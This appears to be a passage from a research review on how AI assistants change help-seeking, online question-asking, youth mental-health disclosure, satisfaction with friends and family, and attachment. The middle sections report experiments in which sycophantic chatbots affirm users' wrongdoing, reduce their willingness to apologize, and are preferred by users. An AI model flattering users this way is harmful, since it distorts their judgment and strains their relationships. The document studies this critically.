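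Meetings and email threads are a poor measure of help-seeking. Many meetings are held whether or not anyone has a question, and the logs don't include questions asked in person. Dillon and colleagues also studied an early product that few of each participant's coworkers had. They found large changes only in habits that one person can change alone, and asking a coworker for help is also a habit of that kind.

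Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, asked about help directly in a study of 248 American office workers who used AI at least a few times a week. Each read ten short descriptions of a task at a fictional company, in which the worker had completed the task either alone or with AI, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would value, seek and use a particular colleague's feedback. The average rating was 0.24 points lower when the worker had used AI.

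The reduction was largest for coming up with ideas (0.41 points) and checking a piece of work (0.26). For looking up information, the difference was 0.12 and not significant, partly because participants were least inclined to ask a colleague about facts in the first place. They were most inclined to ask a colleague for reassurance, and the difference there was also small and not significant. On this evidence, the bookkeeper probably loses little contact by asking an assistant about a spreadsheet formula. She loses more by asking it how firmly to word a reminder, since a colleague would have read the draft and might have told her something about the client.

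These are intentions, and people do not always predict their own behaviour well. Every participant also saw a description without AI first, and ratings drifted down slightly as the study went on, although Chow and colleagues adjusted for the order. The results do fit an older explanation that people hesitate to ask for help because they weigh the benefit against the risk of looking incompetent or owing a favour. An assistant lowers the benefit of asking another person, because the worker already has an answer, and lets the worker avoid both risks. Chow and colleagues cite another study in which people felt less indebted after getting help from AI than from colleagues, and wanted to use AI again as a result.

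Reports from workplaces also suggest that people choose AI because it is easy to ask. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), developers typically agreed that they turned to AI for feedback sooner than to teammates. They disagreed that AI's feedback was more helpful, though they were undecided when they answered again at the end of ordinary working days. People may therefore stop asking colleagues well before an assistant gives better answers.

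*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the same habit among the company's own staff. The company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Many now took questions to its assistant Claude first. Some senior engineers missed having junior colleagues come to them, although one added that the juniors got better answers and learned faster. About half said they worked with their teams as much as before. The answers were not anonymous, the company sells the product, and its staff are far from typical, so the study is better evidence of what can happen than of how often it does.

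One employee there said that 80 to 90% of questions now went to Claude, but also that there were far more questions than before. Someone who used to ask colleagues ten questions a week and now asks fifty in total, 80% of them to an assistant, still asks colleagues ten. If 90% went to the assistant, colleagues would get five. The number of questions people ask an assistant is therefore a poor measure of how many fewer a colleague gets, and the bookkeeper's forty may overstate her loss for the same reason.

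The largest numbers come from a commercial survey of over 22,000 people by MyIQ, which sells intelligence tests and cognitive training. TechRadar's *Report warns employees are increasingly asking AI questions* reports that 74% of regular AI users now ask AI what they once asked colleagues. The survey also found that 59% of workers said they asked colleagues for second opinions less often than before using AI, according to FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers*. These figures rely on people's memory of how they used to work, and the survey had no comparison group, so remote work or layoffs could have reduced the same conversations.

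By contrast, *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* reports a field experiment in which adopting AI led more pairs of employees to work together or share knowledge. The researchers propose that this happened because AI frees time for collaboration and makes people more valuable to one another as sources of knowledge. Earlier research cited by Chow and colleagues suggests a similar possibility. It found that frequent users of AI at work were lonelier, but they also felt a stronger need for company and helped colleagues more.

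The findings can be partly reconciled. A worker might ask nearby colleagues fewer small questions and still join more projects. The company would then see more collaboration, while its newcomers got to know fewer people well. Colleagues also play a social and motivational role, though AI may take over part of that as well. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports that people working with AI described more positive emotions, and concludes that AI can fill part of this role. A field experiment registered as *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration* is due to run until February 2027. It compares people working alone and in teams, with and without AI, and could show more clearly how they work with peers and supervisors.

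### Classmates who pass on an assistant's answer

Someone who is asked a question may also turn to an assistant. Hou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*, interviewed 17 computing students at seven North American universities between June and October 2024. Thirteen said that AI now often acted as an intermediary between students who asked for help and those who gave it.

Some students told classmates to ask ChatGPT themselves. One first-year student said that anyone who admits to struggling is likely to hear "just ChatGPT that instead". Others put a classmate's question to ChatGPT and passed on the reply. One student who did this was thanked warmly but felt she had done nothing. This second kind of exchange still looks like one student helping another, so a survey that counted requests for help would show no change.

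Asking an assistant instead of another person also affects people who avoid AI. A student who had never used it asked her friends for a push in the right direction and got code that she believed came from ChatGPT. She felt that she was using AI indirectly whether she wanted to or not. Other students said that classmates used to ask about homework in Discord group chats, but hardly anybody wrote there anymore. Students without an assistant then have fewer people to ask and fewer of their classmates' questions to learn from.

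This suggests a limit to what one person can regain by giving up AI. Zhao and colleagues' participants could ask friends and coworkers for help, but these people still had their own assistants. If most people in an office or a course use AI, a person who stops may get a forwarded AI answer or a suggestion to try ChatGPT. The effect on social life when everyone uses assistants could therefore differ a good deal from what such an experiment finds for one user at a time.

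Students also described what they missed. One said that he and his friends no longer asked each other for help when ChatGPT could solve the problem, and that he had found comfort in struggling through an assignment together. A fourth-year student on the board of an honour society noticed that beginners and experienced students had less contact. Several valued conversations with teachers and classmates because they learned things they had not thought to ask about. Eleven of the 17 students had noticed effects on their community, such as greater isolation.

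AI also helped some students. Two were stuck less often, and one of them no longer spent whole evenings on a single problem. Others were glad they didn't have to judge whether someone was in a hurry or in a bad mood before asking. Hou and colleagues call the changes anecdotal and ask for research to confirm them. Interviews with seventeen volunteers can't show how common these experiences are, and students may blame AI for a loss of contact that began with remote teaching. The interviews are most useful for documenting the forwarded answer, a form of displacement that the larger studies don't measure.

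### Questions to strangers online

Public forums are the best place to look for a change over several years, because researchers can count the questions posted there. The clearest case is Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Monthly new questions fell 76%, from 108,563 in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to 25,566 in December 2024, according to *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026). AI probably didn't cause all of the decline, and the paper describes it as accelerating one that also had other causes.

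The mix of questions shifted toward harder ones, as one would expect if people were taking the easy ones to an assistant. For *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had an AI model sort 54,600 questions by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT's release to under 7% three years later, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The drop in basic questions was concentrated in popular subjects, on which AI models have the most training data.

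These are shares of a shrinking total. If they held for the whole site, programmers posted roughly 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022 and, even at the later share of 54%, fewer than 14,000 in December 2024. The number of hard questions therefore doesn't seem to have grown, and people have probably taken some of those elsewhere too.

The pattern is different on Reddit, a site with thousands of communities on different subjects. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compares 26 communities where people ask for factual advice, for instance about law, money or broken computers, with 90 hobby communities, such as knitting and houseplants, where a chatbot is a less obvious substitute. The comparison covers December 2021 to May 2022 and the same six months a year later, after ChatGPT's release.

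Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities. The rise could be due to chance, but the 95% confidence interval excludes any decline larger than 3.4%. Ibrahim and Zaki also checked whether AI-written posts could be hiding a loss of human ones. They estimate that such posts increased by 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities. An increase of about 5 points would be needed to hide an 8.3% decline, the smallest that earlier researchers had reported for Reddit. The check suggests that AI-written posts are not hiding a decline that large, but it doesn't rule this out, because the upper end of the estimate reaches 5 points under some of their assumptions.

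They also suggest why earlier studies disagree. They repeated their comparison at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found that some kinds of community had been growing or shrinking steadily for years. Communities for idle curiosity, where people ask for simple explanations or the name of a half-remembered song, lost 18% of their posts after the launch. They had already been losing about 18% a year, so a researcher who didn't know the earlier trend could easily have attributed the loss to ChatGPT.

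The main result covers only the first six months, when far fewer people used ChatGPT than now. In 2024 and 2025 the advice communities had 24% more posts relative to the hobby communities than in 2021 and 2022. In the same period Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit and began to show AI summaries in its search results, and Ibrahim and Zaki can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of chatbots. Some people may also have stopped asking while others, who found Reddit through a search engine, began, and the total number of posts wouldn't show this.

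The contrast between the sites makes sense if people want different things from them. A programmer can run the code an assistant suggests and see whether it works, but someone deciding whether to sue a landlord may want to hear from people who have done it. The losses on Stack Overflow may matter less for social integration than their size suggests, because a question to strangers seldom leads to a lasting relationship. But they show how fast people can stop asking each other when an assistant handles the task well, which is a warning for offices and classrooms, where more depends on people asking each other.

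### Young people and mental health

Failing to ask another person for help could do the most damage when the problem is mental health. About one in eight Americans aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for mental health advice, according to *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice* (2025), a survey of 1,055 young people by McBain and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open*. Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025) reports that use was most common among those aged 18 to 21. Of the 112 users in the sample, 104 found the advice somewhat or very helpful.

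*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (2026), a later survey published in *JAMA Pediatrics*, found that about one in five young people in the US had used chatbots for mental health advice as of November 2025. MedBound Times' *1 in 5 U.S. Youths Use AI Chatbots for Mental Health Advice* reports from the survey that this was about 8.2 million people, that 92% of them called the advice helpful, and that more than 63% had told nobody about it, including family, friends and healthcare providers.

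The first survey defined mental health advice as "advice or help when feeling sad, angry, or nervous". That covers a teenager who is nervous about an exam as well as one who is seriously depressed, so the figures include many people who would otherwise have talked to a friend or a parent rather than a therapist, and many who would have talked to nobody. The silence of the 63% has the same two possible explanations. A boy who tells only a chatbot that he is unhappy may have stopped confiding in his sister, or he may never have confided in anyone and now has at least put the problem into words.

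Users' satisfaction with an assistant's advice doesn't show how it affects whether they seek help from other people. Helpful advice could make a visit to a counsellor unnecessary, make it seem less urgent than it is, or persuade someone to go. To learn which happens most, researchers would have to give a random group of young people access to an assistant and compare how often they and a group without access talk to family, doctors and counsellors. They would also have to analyze people with serious symptoms separately, since an average could hide a delay for the few who need treatment soon.

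### Assistants as a route to human help

An assistant can make it easier to approach another person. A worker who has tried a problem with AI first may have a clearer question and be less afraid of wasting a colleague's time. Chow and colleagues cite an early study in which employees sought help sooner when they could do so more anonymously. Some of Anthropic's staff said they took routine questions to Claude and harder ones that depended on context to colleagues. One estimated depending on the team 80% less, but called the remaining 20% crucial.

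Chow and colleagues' experiment has the best evidence on what might encourage people to ask colleagues for help. In half of the situations with AI, the worker used it privately, and in the other half, in a shared workspace where colleagues could see the conversation. Willingness to seek a colleague's help was 0.31 points higher in the shared workspace. The average reduction of 0.24 points therefore combines a drop of roughly 0.4 with private use and one of roughly 0.1 with shared use. Participants explained that colleagues in the shared workspace would already know the background and could see that the person asking had made an effort.

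Most people use assistants privately at work, and many would dislike having colleagues see every question they ask. A newcomer who is embarrassed about not knowing something may stop asking even the assistant. The difference may also not carry over from an imagined office to a real one, where colleagues are busy and may never open the shared workspace.

A simpler option is for the assistant to suggest asking a person when that person is likely to know better. When the bookkeeper asks about the hotel breakfast, an assistant can explain the usual tax rules, but the firm may have its own rule, which the woman at the next desk would know. Pointing this out makes the answer more accurate, so the assistant doesn't need a view about the bookkeeper's social life to do it. Assistants may have fewer occasions to suggest a person as companies connect them to internal documents. In Chow and colleagues'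 experiment, though, people were about equally willing to ask a colleague whether or not the assistant had access to the company's files.

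## Affirming answers and satisfaction with friends and family

An assistant can also change how people feel about the conversations they still have with friends and family. Suppose the bookkeeper misses her sister's birthday lunch because of work, her sister is hurt, and they quarrel. That evening the bookkeeper tells an assistant about it, and it replies that she was under a lot of pressure and did what she had to. She feels better and gives the answer a thumbs-up. When her sister phones the next day, the bookkeeper has to explain herself from the beginning, hear how long the others waited at the restaurant, and perhaps apologize.

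After some weeks of such evenings, she could find the phone calls with her sister less satisfying, even though her sister behaves as she always has. The assistant affirms what she did, so she feels understood after typing a few lines, and getting her sister to understand her starts to seem like more work. Panelists quoted in Harvard University's *If you’re boring, it’s good to know that you’re being boring* (2026) similarly worried that users would hold everyone to the "infinitely patient and sycophantic standards" of chatbots.

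None of this requires the assistant to displace contact with friends and family. The bookkeeper might phone her sister as often as before but enjoy the calls less, and a count of her contacts would show no change.

### Feeling understood after one conversation

Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues (May 2026) tested these steps in five preregistered studies with 3,075 American adults. All the chatbots ran on the same November 2024 version of GPT-4o and differed only in how they were set up. The researchers instructed one chatbot to be sycophantic. For a neutral one, they had the model answer without any instruction about taking sides, then remove any validating language from its answer. They added the second step because language models tend to affirm users by default.

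In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on. They then rated how important several kinds of support would be in a conversation about it, either with someone close to them or with a chatbot. The kinds they associated with close friends and family were emotional support (comfort and care) and esteem support (reassurance about one's worth). In the second study, 391 people discussed their situation with one of the two chatbots. Those who used the sycophantic one reported more emotional support (d = 0.54) and more esteem support (d = 0.73), which are medium to large differences for a single conversation.

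In the third study, 592 participants named the person they would normally turn to, talked to a chatbot, and then answered questions about a future conversation with that person on the same subject. After talking to the sycophantic chatbot, they expected to need somewhat more effort to be understood (d = 0.18) and felt less need to talk about the matter further (d = 0.26). These effects are small, and the study did not check whether the later conversation took place or how it went.

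People may have correctly predicted the extra effort, rather than expecting it because they were comparing a friend with a chatbot. If the assistant has persuaded the bookkeeper that she was right to miss the lunch, she now disagrees with her sister more than she did before, so explaining herself will take more effort.

Ibrahim and colleagues looked for the reason with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through something in between. They considered four candidates: how helpful the conversation was, how certain it left people, how easy it was, and how far they felt understood. For any one of them, the calculation is

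$$\text{total effect}=c'+a\times b$$

Here $a$ is how much the sycophantic chatbot raises a feeling, such as being understood, and $b$ is how much more effort people expect for each extra point of that feeling, among users of the same chatbot. The remainder, $c'$, is the part of the chatbot's effect on expected effort that doesn't pass through the feeling. If $a$ were 1 point and $b$ were 0.1, feeling understood would account for a 0.1-point increase in expected effort.

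The researchers assigned chatbots at random, so $a$ is a causal effect. But they didn't randomize how understood people felt, so $b$ is only a correlation. Someone whose sister is a poor listener may feel especially well understood by a chatbot and also expect a hard conversation with her sister, which would make $b$ too large. The researchers adjusted for how close people were to the person they named, but a close sister can still be a poor listener. A mediation result can therefore be consistent with the proposed mechanism without establishing it. It also covers only expectations right after one conversation, so it can't explain a change in satisfaction weeks later.

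### Three weeks of personal advice

For the longest study, Ibrahim and colleagues recruited a sample of 1,364 people that matched the US census in age, gender and ethnicity, and randomly divided them into four groups. One group talked to a sycophantic chatbot, one to a neutral chatbot, and one to a challenging chatbot that pointed out flaws in their reasoning. The fourth had no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot had twelve conversations of at least seven turns each over three weeks. They chose from 16 subjects, all of which involved doing something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

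Users of the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral chatbot, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 (d = 0.20). They also became nearly as likely to turn to the chatbot for personal advice as to close friends or family. The time they spent with others did not change, and their mood and general emotional well-being did not differ from those of the other chatbots' users.

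A difference of 0.19 points would result if about one person in five marked an answer one step lower. A person picked at random from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than one picked from the neutral group about 56 times in 100. With roughly 340 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be between about 0.05 and 0.35.

Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, which is a further reason for caution. The researchers named four primary outcomes in advance: preference for AI over people as a source of advice, feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility (willingness to accept that one may be wrong) and self-enhancement (seeing oneself too favourably). Their abstract and discussion claim an effect on only the first of these. The secondary and exploratory measures formed a longer list, and any of them could differ by chance. Feeling understood by other people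 is the outcome closest to the proposed mechanism, so a clear drop there would have made the fall in satisfaction much more convincing.

Comparing the sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one separates the effect of affirmation from the effect of talking to a chatbot at all, which earlier studies had not done, but it also limits the result. The group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, so it has no weekly record of satisfaction to compare with the others'. The neutral chatbot might itself have made people more satisfied with their friends, for example by helping them prepare for a difficult talk. If so, users of the sycophantic chatbot could be no worse off than people who never ask an AI for advice. Zhao and colleagues' experiment comes closer to comparing AI users with non-users. When their participants gave up assistants, satisfaction rose by a similar amount, though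 the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

The participants asked for personal advice four times a week, on subjects the researchers chose because uncritical affirmation could do harm. Few people use an assistant this way. In Kirk and colleagues' survey, even weekly use for company or support was rare. The effect on an ordinary user over three weeks is therefore probably smaller.

Longer use could work in the opposite direction. The chatbots in the trial started each conversation with no record of earlier ones, but many commercial assistants now remember their users. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people, about 90 questions each, to test how this context changed five models' personal advice. A stored profile of the user increased agreement most, by 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ibrahim and colleagues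 don't know whether the effects they found would grow or level off after three weeks.

### Which assistant people choose

In the last of the five studies, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, without knowing which was which, and picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say its advice was objective.

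An assistant trained on such choices would become more sycophantic, and if the three-week result holds, its users would become a little less satisfied with other people.

Other experiments suggest that the preference for affirming answers depends on the alternative. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary AI with two sycophantic versions and a deliberately objective one. Participants felt less respected by the objective AI than by any other (3.66, against 4.47 for the most sycophantic version) and were less satisfied with it. But they didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. They also exchanged about the same number of messages with all four, between 3.3 and 3.6 per discussion. People may mind losing affirmation more than they welcome extra, or an ordinary assistant may already affirm them as much as they like.

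Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, go further and report that participants did not prefer greater sycophancy. They gave AI advice to 1,500 people across 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences. On average, the advice moved people away from their initial leanings, contrary to what most of the experts they surveyed had predicted. This effect was smaller when the advice was more sycophantic. They also found that leading models are not becoming more sycophantic over time.

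These results are encouraging for many uses of assistants, but they may not apply to a quarrel with a sister. Someone deciding how to invest has reason to value information because she wants the decision to turn out well. After a quarrel, she may mainly want to hear that she isn't a bad person, and Ibrahim and colleagues' participants chose accordingly.

### Willingness to apologize

If affirmation makes people surer that they were right, it could harm a relationship directly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, examined this, beginning with how often 11 leading models endorse what users have done. On requests for advice, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they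 were in the wrong. The community had judged every one of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. Stanford University (2026) reports that when one user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, a model replied that his actions seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight turns. All participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing or changing their behaviour. The table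 shows how each rating differed with the sycophantic AI, compared with the critical one.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The 10% reduction is about half a point, from a little under 5. Effects were smaller for real conflicts, as one would expect, because people know far more about their own quarrels than a chatbot does and have often made up their minds. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received affirmation. The sycophantic replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the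 difference.

Participants nevertheless rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to want to use the same AI again. They also trusted it more, and many called it objective or fair. A warm tone did not change how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Believing that a person had written the reply did not change these either, although it made participants trust the reply more.

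Labels don't seem to solve the problem either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested them on 2,800 people who talked to a sycophantic AI about a real dispute. Participants saw no label, a notice that the chatbot was not human, a warning about sycophancy, or that warning plus a description of sycophancy's social harms. The warnings changed how people saw the chatbot, but not its influence on how right they felt or how willing they were to make up.

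The main weakness of Cheng and colleagues' experiments is that they had no neutral AI. One reply endorsed the user's conduct and the other disapproved of it, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from affirmation making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but participants often read them as mild approval. The forum had at least judged the person to be at fault in the imagined conflicts, but there was no such verdict for the real ones, so some participants who became more willing to apologize may have done nothing wrong.

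In an additional study with 1,099 participants, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic AI did not lead people to blame others more. The two results are compatible, because blaming someone is different from feeling in the right or refusing to make up. A person can blame her sister no more than before and still see less reason to phone her. Ibrahim and colleagues also mostly compare sycophantic AI with neutral AI, which is a smaller contrast than one between praise and criticism. If that explains the difference, much of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found comes from being criticized. That effect would still matter when choosing how an assistant should reply, since a friend might well have criticized the user. But removing flattery from an assistant would then do less for users' relationships than one would expect from the figures in the table.

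### The case for friction between people

Social psychologist Anat Perry argues in *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary published with Cheng and colleagues' paper, that sycophantic AI distorts people's social judgments and behaviour. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Perry explained that advice from other people is often uncomfortable because they disagree or tell us that we behaved badly, and that this teaches us how to get along with others. The more of our feedback comes from something that only agrees, the less we learn. The philosopher Carissa Véliz made a similar point at Harvard, calling other people's frustration painful but "valuable feedback".

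Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) extend this argument in *Against frictionless AI*. They define friction as difficulty in pursuing a goal, often with frustration and corrective feedback. They think a moderate amount helps people learn and find meaning in what they do, while too much overwhelms them. Friends disagree, disappoint and need help at bad times, and dealing with this is part of how two people build a history together. They also think loneliness is useful because, like hunger, it is an unpleasant signal that leads people to act, for instance by calling a friend or accepting an invitation they would normally turn down. An AI companion that relieves loneliness may also remove this motivation to seek out other people.

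Zohar and colleagues distinguish AI from washing machines and spellcheckers, which also remove effort and which hardly anyone wants to give up. They argue that those machines remove tedious effort from which people gain little, while AI also removes effort that is good for them. This is persuasive only if one can tell the two kinds of effort apart. The bookkeeper probably learns something when her sister describes the wait at the restaurant. But she may learn nothing from a relative who finds fault with everything she does, and could reasonably prefer an assistant's company that evening.

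The argument also has less evidence for relationships than for study and work. Zohar and colleagues cite experiments in which effort improved memory or made a task feel more meaningful, and extend the idea to friendship partly by analogy. Cheng and colleagues' experiments provide some direct support, since people who met with disagreement admitted fault more often in their letters. Nobody has yet followed people long enough to see whether those who avoid friction become worse at handling it.

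Clinical psychology gives a reason to expect this for anxious people. *Social friction vs. cognitive efficiency* applies the idea of a safety behaviour, something a person does to avoid a feared situation. A student who takes every question to an AI because she dreads a teacher's criticism feels relieved each time, but she never learns that the criticism is bearable, so her fear persists. Denton and colleagues add that affirmation without demands in return may give people fewer chances to practise disagreement and compromise. They also think that AI could relieve social anxiety or make up for gaps in social skills if people use it alongside other support.

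### People with nobody who understands them

The argument for friction assumes that people have friends or family. Zohar and colleagues themselves write that it would be cruel to deny AI company to an 85-year-old widow who has neither, or to someone whose disability keeps them at home. Feeling lonely can't prompt the widow to see friends if she has none left. Roughly half of Americans over sixty say they feel lonely, depending on how surveys phrase the question, according to an essay by Zohar's co-author Paul Bloom, excerpted in ISPR's *AI is about to solve loneliness. That’s a problem* (2025). Zohar and colleagues worry most about adolescents, who are still learning how to make friends and need the corrective feedback more.

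Age is only a rough guide, because someone can also be surrounded by people and find that none of them understands her. A woman who has left her family's church may hear from an assistant, for the first time, that her reasons make sense. If she is then less satisfied with conversations at home, she may have noticed what they lacked. A fall in satisfaction with friends and family is therefore not always harmful. It could lead her to look for people who understand her better, or to stop looking because the assistant is enough.

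The existing studies can't show which is more common. Ibrahim and colleagues' third study required participants to name someone they would normally go to for advice, which probably excluded people who had no one to name. In the three-week trial, the strength of people's social networks made no difference to the effects on the primary outcomes. That is some evidence against the idea that only isolated people come to prefer a sycophantic chatbot's advice, but the researchers don't report whether the same was true of the effects on satisfaction.

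An assistant can also make someone feel understood without taking their side against everyone else. In the interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), about half of the participants said AI had little or no effect on their relationships, and the other half said it helped. One man, Richard, was in conflict with his parents when an AI suggested feelings behind their behaviour that he had not considered. He became more willing to talk to them and felt closer to his family. Participants who found AI helpful in this way tended to use it less over time. These are self-reports from a small number of people, and someone whom an assistant had flattered might also say it helped. But Richard's AI drew his attention to his parents' point of view, and Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. The bookkeeper's assistant could likewise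 ask how the lunch looked to her sister.

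## Attachment that grows while enjoyment fades

The bookkeeper may keep telling her assistant about her day even if she enjoys it less than she used to. Psychologists distinguish liking an activity, which is the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, which is the urge to start or continue. The two usually occur together, but a person can have one without the other. The best-known example is addiction. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* explains that people with an addiction may want a drug intensely long after it has stopped giving them pleasure. Many people experience a milder version when they scroll on their phones in bed.

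A rating a user gives right after a conversation mostly measures liking on that day. If part of the pleasure is novelty, a rating from day one will overestimate how much the user likes the assistant on day twenty. It also doesn't show whether the user will come to miss the assistant. Kirk and colleagues measured liking and wanting for four weeks while varying how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users.

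### Adjusting how much an AI seeks a relationship

Relationship-seeking is behaviour by which an AI acts like someone forming a bond. Kirk and colleagues include humour, simulated emotion, claims to have lived through things, and signs of personal investment in the user. They controlled all this with a steering vector. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through many layers before the model produces its next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model toward a trait:

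$$h'=h+\lambda v$$

Here $h$ stands for the original activations, $v$ for the steering vector and $\lambda$ for its strength. The researchers trained $v$ on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. Adding $v$ makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes relationship-avoiding replies more likely. They applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, at strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0 the model behaves as usual.

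The researchers used a steering vector instead of instructing the model to be warm or formal, because users can talk a model out of such instructions. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, instructed models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. However, at higher strengths the vector also made the model more sycophantic, so some of the effects of warmth may be effects of flattery.

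In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five strengths, with about 400 people at each. They also randomly assigned the subject (personal and emotional matters or UK policy) and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. About nine in ten of those who started finished the trial. A second study gave 1,506 other people a single session with the AI and questioned them again about a month later.

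### Twenty conversations in four weeks

The table compares the two warmer versions (strengths 0.5 and 1) with the two colder ones (−0.5 and −1). All ratings use a scale from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Warmer minus colder |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first conversation | +11 |
| Engaging, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sad that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
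| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The warmer versions lost 0.17 points of engagingness per conversation and the colder ones gained 0.19, so the warmer versions' lead shrank by about 7 points between the first conversation and the twentieth. If both trends had continued, the lead would have disappeared after about twelve more conversations, but nobody knows whether they would have.

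A company that tested these versions for one day would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold, but it would still have picked the version that people found more engaging on day twenty. The overestimate can lead to the wrong choice when warmth has a drawback. Suppose the warmer version also makes more errors, and users mind them as much as a loss of 6 points. The warmer version would then be ahead by 5 points on the first day and behind by 2 on the twentieth.

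Meanwhile, sadness at the end of the week rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones. Kirk and colleagues call this sadness separation distress and use it as their main measure of attachment. Their estimates imply that the difference between warmer and colder versions grew from about 5 points in the first week to about 7 in the last. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI for good, so it may reflect the coming loss more than steadily growing attachment.

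At the end, participants learned that the servers would shut down and could choose to say goodbye. Their pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took up their own time. About 44% did so, and they reported being much sadder that the conversations were ending (66 points, against 36 for the rest), which suggests that the questionnaire measured real feelings. But on average, users of the warmer versions were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than users of the colder ones.

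The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single one. The extra conversations may not have caused the difference, because the researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random. People who agree to talk to an AI every weekday, and keep doing it, may be more conscientious or more drawn to AI than people who sign up for one session.

Outside experiments, people also get upset when they lose a chatbot. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues compared 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play, and in August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder than its predecessor. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika communities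 and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT ones. Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". People who post about a chatbot are hardly typical users, and an unpopular update to any product angers some of its users. But the ChatGPT figures suggest that people also become attached to general-purpose assistants.

### The strongest pull at moderate warmth

Attachment peaked when the AI's warmth was set to a strength of 0.5, as did how engaging people found the AI, how much they saw it as a friend and how much they wanted AI companionship in future. At full strength, people liked the AI less and became less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the unease people feel about robots that look almost human. The study tested only five strengths, so the true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5.

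This makes users' ratings a less reliable safeguard against excessive attachment. People partly rejected the AI at full strength, but liking and attachment peaked at the same strength, so a company that adjusted its assistant's warmth to please users would tend to choose the level at which they become most attached.

Commercial models were already close to that point in 2025. Kirk and colleagues used an AI grader to score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, based on one reply from each model to each of 100 prompts. Relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median model of 2025 corresponded to a strength of 0.28. Because the scores come from single replies, they are better evidence of how a model tends to open a conversation than of how it behaves after a month.

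People who discussed personal matters found the AI more engaging at first than those who discussed policy, but this gap disappeared over the month. Their reliance on the AI (wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions, or acting on its advice) was 7 points higher than the policy group's in the first week and 10 points higher in the fourth. Whether the AI remembered earlier conversations made little difference. Even when it didn't, participants felt that the warmer versions had adapted to them personally.

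### No measurable gain in health

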